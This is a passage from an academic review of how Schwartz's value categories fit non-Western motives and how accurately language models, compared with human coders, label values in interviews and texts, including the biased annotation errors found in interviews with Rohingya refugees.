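If a woman in Durban pays a cousin's school fees and explains it by ubuntu, a coder would label her motive Benevolence. If she takes in a stranger and gives the same reason, the coder would label it Universalism, because Schwartz separates the two values by whether the helper is in frequent contact with the person helped.

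More importantly, the Benevolence label leaves out how she understands herself. Schwartz's circle puts the pursuit of one's own success opposite concern for others. If people become fully human through their relationships, helping the cousin is part of the woman's own development, and she may not feel she has given anything up. A coder who inferred from Benevolence that personal success matters less to her would be guessing.

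Personality research gives some indirect support for a separate category. Psychologists built the South African Personality Inventory from how speakers of the country's 11 official languages describe people. Sheppard and colleagues report that it has two factors for how people behave in relationships, which include the agreeableness factor of the usual Western model. Compared with White South Africans, Black South Africans used more specific behaviour and context in their descriptions, such as looking after friends who are ill, and fewer general traits, such as "outgoing". Coders have to infer more to get from such descriptions to a general value.

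Steyn and Msweli asked whether Africans hold the values of ubuntu more than other people do. They chose 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to represent those values. They then compared the answers of more than 3,000 people in Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe with those of more than 6,000 in Australia, Britain and the United States. They ignored differences smaller than about 10 percentage points or, for questions with a numerical scale, a fifth of a standard deviation. The African respondents scored higher on five questions, lower on eight and about the same on six. For example, they trusted their neighbourhoods more but were less likely to give to charity. Steyn and Msweli suggest that ubuntu may be more an aspiration or a mark of identity than a philosophy people live by.

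That conclusion depends heavily on the survey questions used as stand-ins for ubuntu. Steyn and Msweli call their choice of questions subjective. They measure empathy with a single question, about better living conditions for people from poorer countries, and under "community" they count putting locals ahead of immigrants as a sign of ubuntu. That round of the survey has no data from South Africa. The comparison also requires scalar invariance, and Steyn and Msweli assumed the survey was valid. They warn that calling ubuntu less prevalent in Africa risks misrepresenting it.

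The study also counts a value as emic only if people in the region endorse it more often than outsiders do, but Pike's distinction concerns where a category comes from. People can explain their actions by an ideal that they often fail to live up to, and a coder needs to know the ideal to understand the explanation. Still, the study is a useful warning against reading ubuntu into an interview just because the speaker is Kenyan.

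### Religious duty and reliance on God

A coder using Schwartz's ten values would usually file religious duty under Tradition, which includes being devout. That label suits someone who keeps her grandparents' faith but fits a convert badly. Suppose a young Brazilian leaves her family's Catholic parish for a Pentecostal church and gives it a tenth of her wages. She is devout, but she has broken with her family's customs. Based on Schwartz's circle of values, a coder would expect her to dislike novelty, when she may have acted out of obedience to God, whatever her relatives thought.

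Schwartz considered an eleventh type, spirituality, for values that give life meaning. It met his definition of a value type, but he doubted that it followed from the universal requirements behind the other ten. To test it, he checked whether five items formed a separate region on each sample's map. Even after he lowered the requirement to three of the five, he found such a region in just 42% of samples. Across all the samples, being devout and detachment from worldly concerns fell most often under Tradition, a spiritual life and meaning in life under Benevolence, and inner harmony under Universalism.

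He concluded that spirituality isn't a reliable type across cultures, which is a fair reason to leave it off a universal list. But it doesn't justify leaving it off a coder's list, because people in about two out of five samples did treat spiritual values as a separate group. A coder who interviews someone from one of those places has no label for those values.

Reliance on God involves a belief about how the world works, and adding more values to the list wouldn't capture it. Suppose a market trader doesn't insure his stall because he believes God will provide. A coder might label this Tradition, or Humility under the 2012 scheme, or might conclude that he cares little for Security. That conclusion would be wrong if he wants safety as much as anyone but expects it to come from God. Psychologists study such beliefs separately as "social axioms", and religiosity and fate control are two of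 the five main kinds they have found.

### A list that started in China

In the 1980s, Michael Bond, a psychologist working in Hong Kong, organised an international network of researchers to build a survey from Chinese rather than Western values. They asked Chinese social scientists for the key values of their culture and drew up a list of 40, the Chinese Value Survey. It includes filial piety, thrift, having a sense of shame, having few desires, chastity in women, and repaying both the good and the evil done by others.

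The group gave the list to university students in 22 countries and found four dimensions in the countries' average scores. Three correlated strongly with dimensions that Geert Hofstede had already found with a Western survey of work values. The fourth, which Bond's group called Confucian work dynamism, matched none of Hofstede's. Its items include ordering relationships by status and protecting face. The dimension correlated at 0.70 with economic growth from 1965 onwards.

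A Chinese list mostly found differences that a Western one had already found, plus one it had missed. This is roughly what we would expect if values are largely shared and every list misses some. The link with economic growth is less informative than it looks. Fan points out that while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore were growing rapidly, mainland China was close to bankruptcy, despite its Confucian heritage.

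The survey is of limited use for coding individuals' motivations because its four dimensions describe differences between countries. Researchers who later analysed individuals' answers found factors that varied between studies, so there is no established Chinese model to replace Schwartz's circular model of values.

Lists of values written by members of a culture also depend on which members write them. When Fan revised the survey in 1995, eight years after the original, he added 20 values, a third of the new list. They included deference to age, personal connections (*guanxi*), obligation to family and nation, and fatalism. He deleted solidarity with others because he said Chinese people had long since abandoned it in practice. Fan also says that the list takes no account of class or region, although a peasant's values differ greatly from an intellectual's.

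### Schwartz's case for completeness

Schwartz had Bond's list in front of him when he argued that his ten types leave out nothing major. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The ten types derive from the three universal requirements of human life, which people everywhere have to meet.
2. Virtually every item on the value lists from different cultures, the Chinese one included, fits one of the ten types.
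3. When local researchers added values they thought were missing, these fell in with the existing types, and the maps showed no large empty areas.
4. So no major type of value is likely to be missing.

Schwartz writes that the evidence provides "no definitive proof" of the last step. He also notes that his samples come only from present-day literate cultures.

Schwartz's third premise is the most impressive because it gave critics a chance to prove him wrong. Researchers added values in 19 samples. Chastity fell within Tradition and cleverness within Achievement, as Schwartz would have predicted. A new region appeared only once, among Polish teachers, where four values related to good citizenship grouped together between Security and Conformity. Among Polish students, the same four values fell within Security.

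Schwartz's method makes it almost impossible to detect a new type of value from a single added item. His lines divide the whole map into wedges, so any added item must land in one of them. A new type can appear only if several related items cluster together, so someone who added one item about what children owe their parents could not have discovered a type, however distinct the value was. The check for empty areas has a similar limit. Schwartz showed that a hole appears when he removes all the values of a higher-order group, such as openness to change, but a much narrower omission might leave no visible hole.

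The ten categories probably do cover nearly every value anyone has named, but that shows little, because two categories, "good for me" and "good for others", would too. Broader categories make values easier to sort, but a coder learns less from the result. A better test is whether people who get the same label for the same reason go on to act alike.

Schwartz's own group has shown that two concerns can both fit a category and still predict different beliefs. Security originally covered both personal safety and the stability of society. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, concern for society's stability strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, while concern for personal safety didn't predict it at all. If two speakers each had one of these concerns, a coder would have labelled both Security, and a reader couldn't tell from the label which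 speaker was likely to worry about immigration.

Researchers have found that they can better predict how people settle conflicts and cope with difficulties when they consider social axioms (general beliefs about how the world works) as well as values. Even a complete list of values would therefore leave some of people's behavior unexplained, as with the trader and his insurance.

Schwartz could fairly reply that he never promised to explain anyone's conduct fully. Broad categories let researchers compare people across many countries, and for that purpose it may not matter much that honouring parents is grouped with politeness. But it matters when a coder writes Conformity beside one man's name, because a reader who knows Schwartz's definition will conclude that the man fears disapproval, when he said only that his mother raised him.

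### A check against Rokeach's list

Another way to test completeness is to check whether Schwartz's categories cover the values on an older list, Rokeach's. In *Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz's Ten Value Types*, de Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues (2022) gave 453 social science students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and a version of Rokeach's. Factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, produced six groups from Schwartz's items and nine from Rokeach's. A second factor analysis sorted these fifteen groups into five larger ones.

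Three of the five drew on both questionnaires, and one drew only on Schwartz's. The remaining one drew only on Rokeach's and includes six values that, according to de Wet and colleagues, Schwartz's short questionnaire doesn't accommodate: self-respect, wisdom, and being broad-minded, independent, imaginative and courageous.

Schwartz's theory probably has room for independence and imagination, which are close to its definition of Self-direction. Even the 21-item questionnaire includes portraits of people who like to make their own decisions, think up new ideas and listen to those who are different. The split may be partly due to format, since Schwartz's items describe a person and Rokeach's name a quality. De Wet and colleagues think the longer questionnaires would probably accommodate all six, because they found matching items in those versions, but they haven't yet repeated the experiment.

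Using Rokeach's list also limited what the study could find, because a list drawn partly from interviews in Michigan was unlikely to contain a Nigerian value that Schwartz had overlooked. De Wet and colleagues also dropped one of its 36 values, salvation, because students without a Protestant background might struggle with the concept or see it as an attempt to push a worldview. This was sensible, but it removed the list's most plainly religious value from a test of whether anything was missing from Schwartz's categories.

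## How accurately models name the values in interviews and texts

Gaps in a list of values affect every coder, human or machine. To measure a model's own errors, researchers keep the list fixed and compare the model's labels with a *reference reading*, usually the labels a panel of people gave the same text. A high score means the model agrees with the panel, which may itself have misread the speakers.

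### Twelve interviews from China

Kostina and colleagues ran such a test on interviews with 12 people in China, who each talked for about two hours about their hopes, their anxieties and the social issues their families faced. Two of the four researchers work for an investment firm, and they wanted to understand the motives behind people's financial habits. The interviews were in Chinese, and expert translators put them into English.

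Six experts (anthropologists, economists and investment specialists) independently coded each interview by choosing the most prominent of Schwartz's 58 specific values. The researchers converted these choices into his ten broad values, and a majority vote decided the top three for each interview.

The experts disagreed a lot. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.389, while researchers who analyse texts usually want at least 0.67. Kostina and colleagues think the task itself is ambiguous, because values overlap and people often express their motives indirectly, especially when they talk about money.

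They therefore also scored each expert against the majority of the other five, to show how well a trained human does. This gives the score of a typical expert, although they call it the "human ceiling". A model could beat it by predicting the majority better than individual experts do.

Anyone can download the four models, which have between 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Kostina and colleagues ran compressed versions and asked each to rank the ten values for every interview.

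### Scoring a list of three

Suppose the experts list the values of the father with the flat as Benevolence, Security and Achievement, in that order, and a model outputs Security, Benevolence and Tradition. Kostina and colleagues would score the model's answer in three ways.

F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the experts' labels that the model found. Both are two out of three here, so F1 is 0.67. The Jaccard score is the number of labels the two lists share divided by the number of different labels across both lists. Here that is two out of four, or 0.5.

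F1 and Jaccard don't depend on the order of the labels. Rank-biased overlap does, because it compares the first label in each list, then the first two, and so on, and averages the overlaps with the most weight on the top of the list. Here the model's list starts with Security and the other with Benevolence, so the overlap at depth 1 is 0. It is 1 at depth 2, where both lists hold the same two values, and 0.67 at depth 3. If the model had put Benevolence first, the overlap at depth 1 would have been 1, but F1 and Jaccard would have stayed the same.

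These are the average scores, multiplied by 100:

| Reader | F1 | Jaccard | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (8 billion parameters) | 24.9 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion) | 50.3 | 38.3 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 52.1 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 56.6 | 44.0 | 37.1 |
| One expert against the other five | 58.2 | 44.5 | 52.0 |

Qwen3, whose lead may come partly from its training data, found the right set of values about as well as a typical expert. The experts' reference reading has only 36 labels, three for each interview, and the gap between Qwen3 and the experts equals about half a label.

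Even so, a score of 57 means that only 1.7 of the three labels were right on average. Someone who picked three of the ten values at random would score 30. The distilled DeepSeek model, a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one, scored below 30. It sometimes produced such garbled text that Kostina and colleagues had to run it again, so its score probably reflects its trouble with the task more than how it interprets Chinese speakers.

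A tougher comparison than random guessing would be to ignore the interviews and always name the three values that the experts chose most often. This would beat random guessing, perhaps by a wide margin if most of the 12 people had similar priorities. Kostina and colleagues don't report this score, so it is hard to say how much of the models' success comes from using what each person said.

Qwen3 was 15 points behind the experts at ranking the values. The order matters because it predicts which choice a person will make when two values conflict. If the father puts Benevolence above Security, he might keep the flat near the school even after its price starts to fall. A model that finds both values but swaps their order would predict that he sells.

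### Prompts, profiles and votes

Kostina and colleagues tried four prompts. The baseline prompt asked for a ranking with explanations. Another added a short profile of the speaker's background, and a third combined the profile with an instruction to stay objective because "there are no good or bad values". The fourth, a bottom-up prompt, had the model start with the 58 specific values, as the experts had, and work up to the ten. The models received each transcript either whole or in segments of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For segmented transcripts, a further prompt merged the results.

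With whole transcripts, the profile raised the average F1 from 46.7 to 49.0, the best result of the eight combinations. With split transcripts, it lowered F1 from 47.5 to 45.8. Combining the profile with the instruction to stay objective lowered F1 by four points on whole transcripts and raised it by one on split ones, compared with the profile alone. These differences all amount to less than two labels out of 36, so they are a weak basis for advice about prompts.

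Bottom-up coding did worst on most measures, particularly with split transcripts, where F1 fell to 41.3. This may be because a model that sorts 58 values and then regroups them has more chances to make mistakes. Models have also struggled in other studies when they lacked a short, fixed list. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) describes work by Jennings and colleagues on transcripts from medical education. GPT-4o applied a human-made list of codes with substantial agreement, but when GPT-4 had to invent the codes, the researchers judged 42% of them unreasonable. The bottom-up prompt was less open-ended, since it still supplied a list.

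Each model's F1 scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 25 points, and so did the experts'. Kostina and colleagues attribute the models' variation to the prompts and to splitting the transcripts. But the average scores for the eight combinations differ by less than eight points, so most of the variation probably comes from the interviews. Some people's values were apparently much easier to identify than others'.

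Combining models helped more than rewording the prompt. Kostina and colleagues merged the rankings of three models at a time, for example by majority vote or by a Borda count, which gives each value points for its position on each list. Both methods raised F1 by 9.5 points over the average single model, but that average includes the very weak DeepSeek model. Adding the gain to the average gives the combined models an F1 of about 55.5, slightly below Qwen3 alone. On ranking, they scored a few points above Qwen3 but well below the experts.

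### Sure of the wrong things

A coder who says "this could be Security or Benevolence" can be more useful than one who always sounds certain, if the doubts fall on the difficult cases. Kostina and colleagues therefore checked whether the models were unsure about the same values as the experts. They counted a model as confident about a value if its answer stayed the same when the prompt changed, and unsure otherwise.

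For each value, the study compared the variation in each model's answers with the variation among the six experts. The correlation was highest for Qwen3, at 0.46, and ranged from 0.31 to 0.38 for the other three models. A model's consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that experts would agree with each other.

Llama and Qwen3 also varied less overall than the experts, which Kostina and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. The margins of error overlap, so the evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek varied almost exactly as much as the experts, but often over different values.

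When Kostina and colleagues added up the labels from all 12 interviews, most models produced roughly the same mix of values as the experts. The main exception was Security, which every model assigned far more often than the experts did. This is an error only if the experts were right. Either way, the models' labels make the interviewees as a group seem more concerned with security than the experts' labels do, and voting among the models can't remove the difference because they all share it.

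These results come from 12 people and four fairly small models, too few to show how well models in general identify Chinese speakers' values. Kostina and colleagues call the work exploratory and plan to test more models, including closed ones.

### Which values models mistake for others

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture of the errors through a larger test with short texts. Models were given 1,000 Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked to rank the three values that best fit each text. The texts came from collections of messages on sensitive topics, inappropriate and appropriate messages, and ethical examples. One text, with the reference label Self-direction, says that people should study and gain knowledge on their own.

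Chetvergov and colleagues ran 21 models and left one out of most of the analysis because more than 40% of its answers were unusable. On average, the other 20 put the reference label first for 68% of the texts and in the top three for 89%. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, put it first for 86%.

Unlike the Chinese reference reading, this one began with models:

1. ValueLlama, a model specialised in values, labelled about 70,000 candidate texts.
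2. GPT-4.1-mini labelled some 43,000 of them again, with the option of saying that none of the ten values applied.
3. The researchers kept the 14,516 texts on which both models agreed.
4. For each value, they selected the 100 texts with the highest scores, with a limit on how many could come from any one source.
5. Two people then labelled each selected text independently, from a pool of 12 annotators who had written definitions of the values.

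At least one of the two people agreed with the models' label for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%.

This procedure makes the test easier than real coding in one respect, because it excludes the texts on which the two models disagreed. These were about two-thirds of the texts both models labelled, and they presumably include most of the ambiguous ones. The procedure also favours models over people, because other models are likely to read a text the same way when two models already agree on it. The test therefore does not show that Gemma 4 reads values better than individual annotators, who matched the reference label 78% of the time.

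In another respect the test was harder for the models, since they saw only the names of the values, while people had the definitions on the screen. A model might therefore have to guess what Schwartz means by Universalism. Still, the average model got 29% wrong even on the 611 texts where both people confirmed the label.

About half of the errors went to a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as Chetvergov and colleagues would expect if each model had made the same number of errors and used each wrong label just as often, but at random. When a model chose a neighbouring value, it usually ranked the reference label second or third. For example, if a model labels the father's story Conformity and the panel labels it Tradition, Tradition is often among the model's top three choices.

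Several of the confusions ran mostly in one direction:

| Reference label | What models chose instead | How often | Reverse error | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | Concern for everyone shrinks to care for individuals |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% | The safety that a rule brings replaces the rule |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | An inherited practice becomes mere obedience |
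| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | Signs of pleasure hide the wish for novelty |

The reasons come from 62 texts on which at least half the models made the same mistake. Suppose a woman says that every railway station in the country should have a lift. She is asking for equal access for people she will never meet, but a model may read this as kindness towards disabled people and choose Benevolence.

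Only the confusion between Stimulation and Hedonism went both ways, as one would expect when two values are hard to tell apart. The other three went one way because models used some labels too rarely. When a model chose Tradition, it was right 91% of the time, but it found only 60% of the Tradition texts. If Tradition and Conformity were simply hard to tell apart, models should have mistaken Conformity for Tradition about as often as the reverse.

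Two of these errors would affect how a model interprets the father's motive. If he bought the flat because his neighbours expected it, a model might identify only the safety it gives his family. If he bought it because his parents had done the same for him, the model might attribute the purchase to obedience to them.

The tendency to read Conformity as Security could also partly explain the surplus of Security in the Chinese interviews. In the Russian texts, models also tended to read Security as Power, mistaking protection for control. Overall, they under-assigned the conservation values (Security, Conformity and Tradition) by three percentage points and over-assigned the openness values by nearly five. So the two studies don't show a shared bias towards conservation values.

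The errors also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-Coder read 80% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence, and GLM-4.7-Flash read 41% of the Achievement texts as Self-direction. SOLAR usually read Hedonism as Stimulation, while Granite did the opposite. Models from the same developer were hardly more alike in their errors than models from different developers. Researchers therefore can't use one model's measured errors to correct another's, even if both models come from the same developer.

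### Longer texts and unstated motives

The Russian texts were short and each seemed to express one value clearly, whereas interviews are long and much of what people say in them has little to do with their values. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on texts closer to interviews, 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The models marked features of the rituals, not values. Some features were easy to see, such as whether people danced, and others took interpretation, such as whether a ritual caused psychological discomfort.

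DeepSeek V3.1, a far larger model than the distilled one in the Chinese study, had the best average F1, at 0.41. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.39. These figures aren't comparable with those for the Chinese interviews, where the task was to choose three labels out of ten, because here the models were detecting mostly rare features. The best models scored above 0.60 on ritual functions, such as whether a ritual was a funeral, and on movements. Scores were below 0.30 on features that took interpretation, which values resemble much more closely.

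For six features, Goodall and colleagues had two independent human codings of each text. The models tended to do well on features people agreed on, such as whether participants sang together, and disagreed with people on features people disagreed on. This supports the view that human agreement limits a model's score, but six features is a small sample, and the models didn't always reach the limit. People rarely marked a feature that was absent but missed about half of those that were present, while most models marked too many.

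The longer the text, the more often models reported values that weren't there. The median text had 653 words, and a two-hour interview is many times longer. Yet splitting the Chinese transcripts into segments gave no consistent benefit, possibly because those models had to produce a top three, which limits how many false labels they can give.

Long interviews also pose problems that short texts don't. In the transcripts from medical education, Jennings and colleagues found that the model read too much into people's tone, lost track of meaning from one part of a transcript to another, and confused hypothetical events with real ones. If the father said he would have sold his car to pay for the flat, a model might record this as a sacrifice he had actually made.

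*Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (van der Veek, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, separates finding values from ranking them. It used 20 conversations in which a chatbot asked people about decisions on public safety. The eight values, which included privacy, safety and fairness, didn't come from Schwartz. Two people coded the conversations and settled their differences by discussion, and three small models did the same task.

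As in the Chinese interviews, the models largely found the same values as the two human coders but ranked them differently. Cohen's kappa, which like alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was at least 0.81 between the models and the coders on whether a value was present. It fell to between 0.54 and 0.57 on how the values ranked, although the coders had reached 0.82 with each other before their discussion. The models also agreed more with one another about the ranking than with the coders.

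The high agreement on which values were present probably wouldn't extend to the father's interview, since people in the Delft conversations often named their values outright because the chatbot had asked about them. The human coders were also computer scientists rather than experts on values. But those weaknesses make the ranking result more telling, because the models struggled with the order even when people had stated their values plainly.

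### How good is the human standard?

All of these scores rely on the human labels being correct, or nearly so, but people often disagree about which values even a single social media post expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly 5,211 posts from X expressed each of Schwartz's nineteen values. Although the participants had to complete a short training and pass a test first, the average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20.

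That figure exaggerates the disagreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero. If two people each see a single, different value in a post, their correlation is slightly negative, although they agree that the other seventeen are absent. If both see none, they agree completely, but the calculation leaves the post out.

By the same measure, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.165, lower than people's agreement with one another. It rose to 0.29 after Epstein and colleagues trained the model further on 600 posts on which people had mostly agreed. People then agreed with the model more than with another person picked at random. A model can exceed the level of agreement between people, the "human ceiling", because it learns what a group tends to see rather than individual quirks.

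The choice of measure can also change whether a model or a person appears more accurate. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a model on 4,503 of the same posts, but measured how far its ratings were from the average of several people's ratings. The model's typical error was 1.45, and an individual person's was 1.74. This measure heavily penalizes a person who gives one value a very high rating that nobody else shares, and favors a labeller whose ratings stay near the middle.

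Epstein and colleagues also found signs of projection. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A majority vote cancels such tendencies only if the panel members hold different values. If six coders all prize achievement, they may agree and still see too much of it in the father.

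*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested the human standard directly, with stronger models than the studies of Schwartz's values used. Three trained people and five models coded 2,560 messages from teachers to an AI assistant, using 72 categories for things like lesson planning and grading. The average Jaccard score was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, so the models did clearly worse by the usual standard.

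An expert in education then compared pairs of codings without knowing who had made them. When the expert had a preference between a human coding and a model's, it was for the human's in 51.5% of cases and the model's in 48.5%, a difference that chance easily explains. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's codings in 59% of comparisons with human ones, GPT-5.5's in 49% and the older GPT-4o's in 40%.

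This is partly because the human coders had trained together for three rounds and shared some habits. They used several categories very rarely, and the expert often thought the models were right to apply them. But this was one expert's judgment, and another might have agreed with the human coders.

For value attribution, the results for individual categories matter more than the average. The expert strongly preferred the human coding in some categories where coders had to infer a purpose the teacher hadn't stated. For teaching pitched at several levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the disputed human labels and 27% of the models'. But for questions meant to make pupils think deeply, the expert endorsed 65% of the models' labels and 23% of the human ones. So human coders don't always infer a purpose better than models, and these results provide no simple rule for predicting when they will.

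Opus also seemed better at assessing its own answers than the models in the Chinese study. People agreed with 83% of the labels it gave its highest confidence ratings and 17% of those it gave its lowest. A researcher could use such ratings to decide which labels a person should check, but would need to test each model first, because Liu and colleagues found the ratings much less informative for some other models. These results don't show how well a model like Opus would rank the father's values, but they are a good reason not to judge it by the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model.

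### Checking with the speaker

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) compared a small model's inferences with people's own views of the values they express. The model inferred Schwartz's ten values from the chat histories of 18 people, with a separate profile for each relationship. Before seeing the results, the participants recorded how they thought their expressed values differed between relationships. Their answers matched the model's significantly more often than chance.

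In early trials, Koo and colleagues noticed that models gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up. They fixed this by adding a "no data" option.

In *AI and My Values*, 20 people chatted with an AI companion in at least six sessions each, usually over several weeks. A model then predicted each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire. Participants compared a chart based on these predictions with one based on their own answers, without knowing which was which, and 15 of the 20 preferred their own. Twelve of the 20 described their cultural identity as at least partly Asian, as did three of the five who preferred the model's chart. These proportions are the same, but the sample is too small to rule out a large difference in accuracy between groups.

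## Coding errors that depend on who is speaking

A model's average score can't show whether it reads some groups of speakers less accurately than others. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which push the labels in no particular direction, from systematic ones, such as when a model does consistently worse on one style of speech or one demographic group. In the statistical sense, which doesn't imply prejudice, a model's errors are *biased* if they vary with the speaker's characteristics, such as sex, schooling or refugee status. A model that misses half of the religious hopes in every group could count as unbiased if the groups are equally religious, but one that misses slightly more of them among refugees would be biased.

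### A difference that isn't there

Suppose researchers interview 500 refugees and 500 local residents about their hopes for their children. In each group, 100 people express a religious hope. A model then labels all 1,000 interviews and misses more of the refugees' religious hopes, perhaps because a translation lost the religious words.

| | Residents | Refugees |
|---|---|---|
| People with a religious hope | 100 | 100 |
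| Of these, the model finds | 90 | 60 |
| Labels the model adds wrongly | 20 | 20 |
| Model's total | 110 (22%) | 80 (16%) |

The model codes 91% of the interviews correctly, but its coding makes the residents look more religious than the refugees. This gap would be statistically significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.02).

If the same 50 misses had been split equally between the two groups, each would have come out at 19%, and the comparison would have been correct even though accuracy was still 91%. A larger sample does not fix biased errors. With ten times as many people, the false gap would still be six points but would look far more certain.

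Random errors also distort comparisons between groups. They shrink real differences and can hide them, though they are unlikely to create false ones. Suppose that 20% of residents and 40% of refugees have religious hopes, and that in both groups the model misses a quarter of these people and wrongly attributes such hopes to 5% of everyone else. It would then report 19% and 33%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 14.

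*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can distort later estimates by an arbitrary amount if its errors are related to the variables under study. This overstates the risk for a simple comparison of percentages between two groups of equal size, where such a model can shift the gap by at most ten points. But if only 8% of people express the hope in question, a ten-point error is larger than the percentage being measured.

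### Regressing the errors on the speakers

To test for bias, researchers need human labels for some of the interviews. They subtract the human label from the model's, so that a wrongly added label counts as +1, a missed one as −1 and a correct answer as 0. They then regress this error on what they know about the speakers, for example:

error = a + b₁ × refugee + b₂ × woman + b₃ × years of schooling + b₄ × income + noise

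In the invented example, the average error is +0.02 for residents and −0.04 for refugees. If refugee status is the only characteristic, a is 0.02 and b₁ is −0.06, which equals the false gap.

An F-test then checks whether all the b's could be zero. It compares the share of error variation that the characteristics jointly explain with the share they would explain by chance. Testing the coefficients together guards against singling out one in a dozen that happens to be large.

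A nonzero constant a does not affect comparisons between groups, because it represents a surplus or shortage of labels that is the same for everybody. It does affect comparisons between labels, such as whether people have more secular hopes than religious ones. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) sets the stricter condition that errors average zero for every combination of characteristics in the analysis. It also points out that different models make different errors, so a finding may depend on which model the researcher chose.

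A model can fail the test even if it treats the same words the same way regardless of who says them. In the example with rates of 20% and 40%, the model made each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, but its average error was −1 point for residents and −7 for refugees because the refugees had more religious hopes to miss. To find out whether a model treats the speakers differently, researchers have to compare the two groups' rates of missed and wrongly added labels.

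A model that tends to overlook a value, such as filial duty, will understate that value most among the people who feel it most often, even if the model's rate of missing it is the same for everyone.

### Hopes for the eldest child

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh and applied this test to 667 that people had coded. Interviewers asked Rohingya refugees, who belong to a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. The interviews averaged about 13 answers of 14 words each.

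Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, using categories they had developed by closely reading some of the transcripts. Ashwin and colleagues analysed 19 of these codes. They adapted a distinction between ambition and aspiration from the philosopher Agnes Callard. An *ambition* is concrete and measurable, such as wanting a daughter to become a doctor, while an *aspiration* is intangible and concerns values, such as wanting her to live with dignity or be a good human being. Aspirations are closer to what psychologists call values, since being a good human being matters in every situation and being a doctor mostly matters at work.

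The sociologists coded aspirations as secular or religious. Another ten codes covered ambitions, including low, high and religious education, marriage, migration and having no ambition. The remaining seven covered parents' ability to fulfil their hopes, including their money, knowledge of the steps involved and reliance on God.

The models were GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time, and two versions of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each code, a model received a definition, four worked examples with explanations, and one interview question with the speaker's answer. It did not receive the rest of the interview or any facts about the speaker. If its errors depended on who was speaking, the cause must have been what people said, how they said it, or what happened to their words before the model received them.

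Some interviews were in Bengali and others in Rohingya. Transcribers translated the Rohingya interviews into Bengali, and software then translated everything into English. Rohingya speech was therefore translated twice and Bengali speech only once, so errors that vary with refugee status could have arisen in translation, before any model assigned a label.

### Which errors followed the speaker

For comparison, Ashwin and colleagues used iQual, a method that trains small models on the sociologists' labels. The last column of the table counts the codes for which the F-test rejected, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that errors were unbiased. Chance alone would produce about one rejection in 19 codes.

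| Method | Accuracy | Average F1 | Codes that failed the bias test |
|---|---|---|---|
| iQual | 96.9% | 0.54 | 1 of 19 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.9% | 0.41 | 10 of 19 |
| Llama 2 | 85.4% | 0.29 | 8 of 19 |
| Llama 2, chat version | 85.1% | 0.27 | 8 of 19 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current models make mistakes. But the way the errors distorted the results is still instructive.

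ChatGPT was more accurate than either version of Llama 2 but failed the bias test on more codes, perhaps partly because bias is easier to detect when there is less random error. Choosing the most accurate of the three models would not have avoided the problem.

ChatGPT's coding distorted a result about parents with low educational ambitions for their child. In the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed such ambitions significantly more often than hosts. In ChatGPT's coding, the refugee coefficient was negative and no longer significant. In ChatGPT's labels, parents whose eldest child was a boy were also more likely to have low ambitions for the child. The sociologists' labels show no such effect, and when Ashwin and colleagues used iQual to enlarge the sample, they found a marginally significant effect in the opposite direction. An aid agency that relied on ChatGPT's labels might have planned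 a campaign for the wrong families.

The detailed regressions show an arguably more troubling pattern, in which ChatGPT overused the label "no ambition" more for parents with less schooling. Other things being equal, this excess, as a share of answers, was about six percentage points larger for a parent with no schooling than for one with ten years of it. ChatGPT also overused the label for low awareness of how to reach a goal more for parents with less schooling, but its overuse of the label for high educational ambitions grew with the parent's schooling.

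This pattern is consistent with stereotyping by social class, but ChatGPT had no information about how long anyone had been to school. Less educated parents may have given vaguer answers, which ChatGPT misclassified as a lack of plans. The prompt could also have contributed. One of its examples of "no ambition" is a parent who can't afford to send a son to school and says that he will have to work. A model that generalised from this example could easily misclassify poverty as a lack of ambition.

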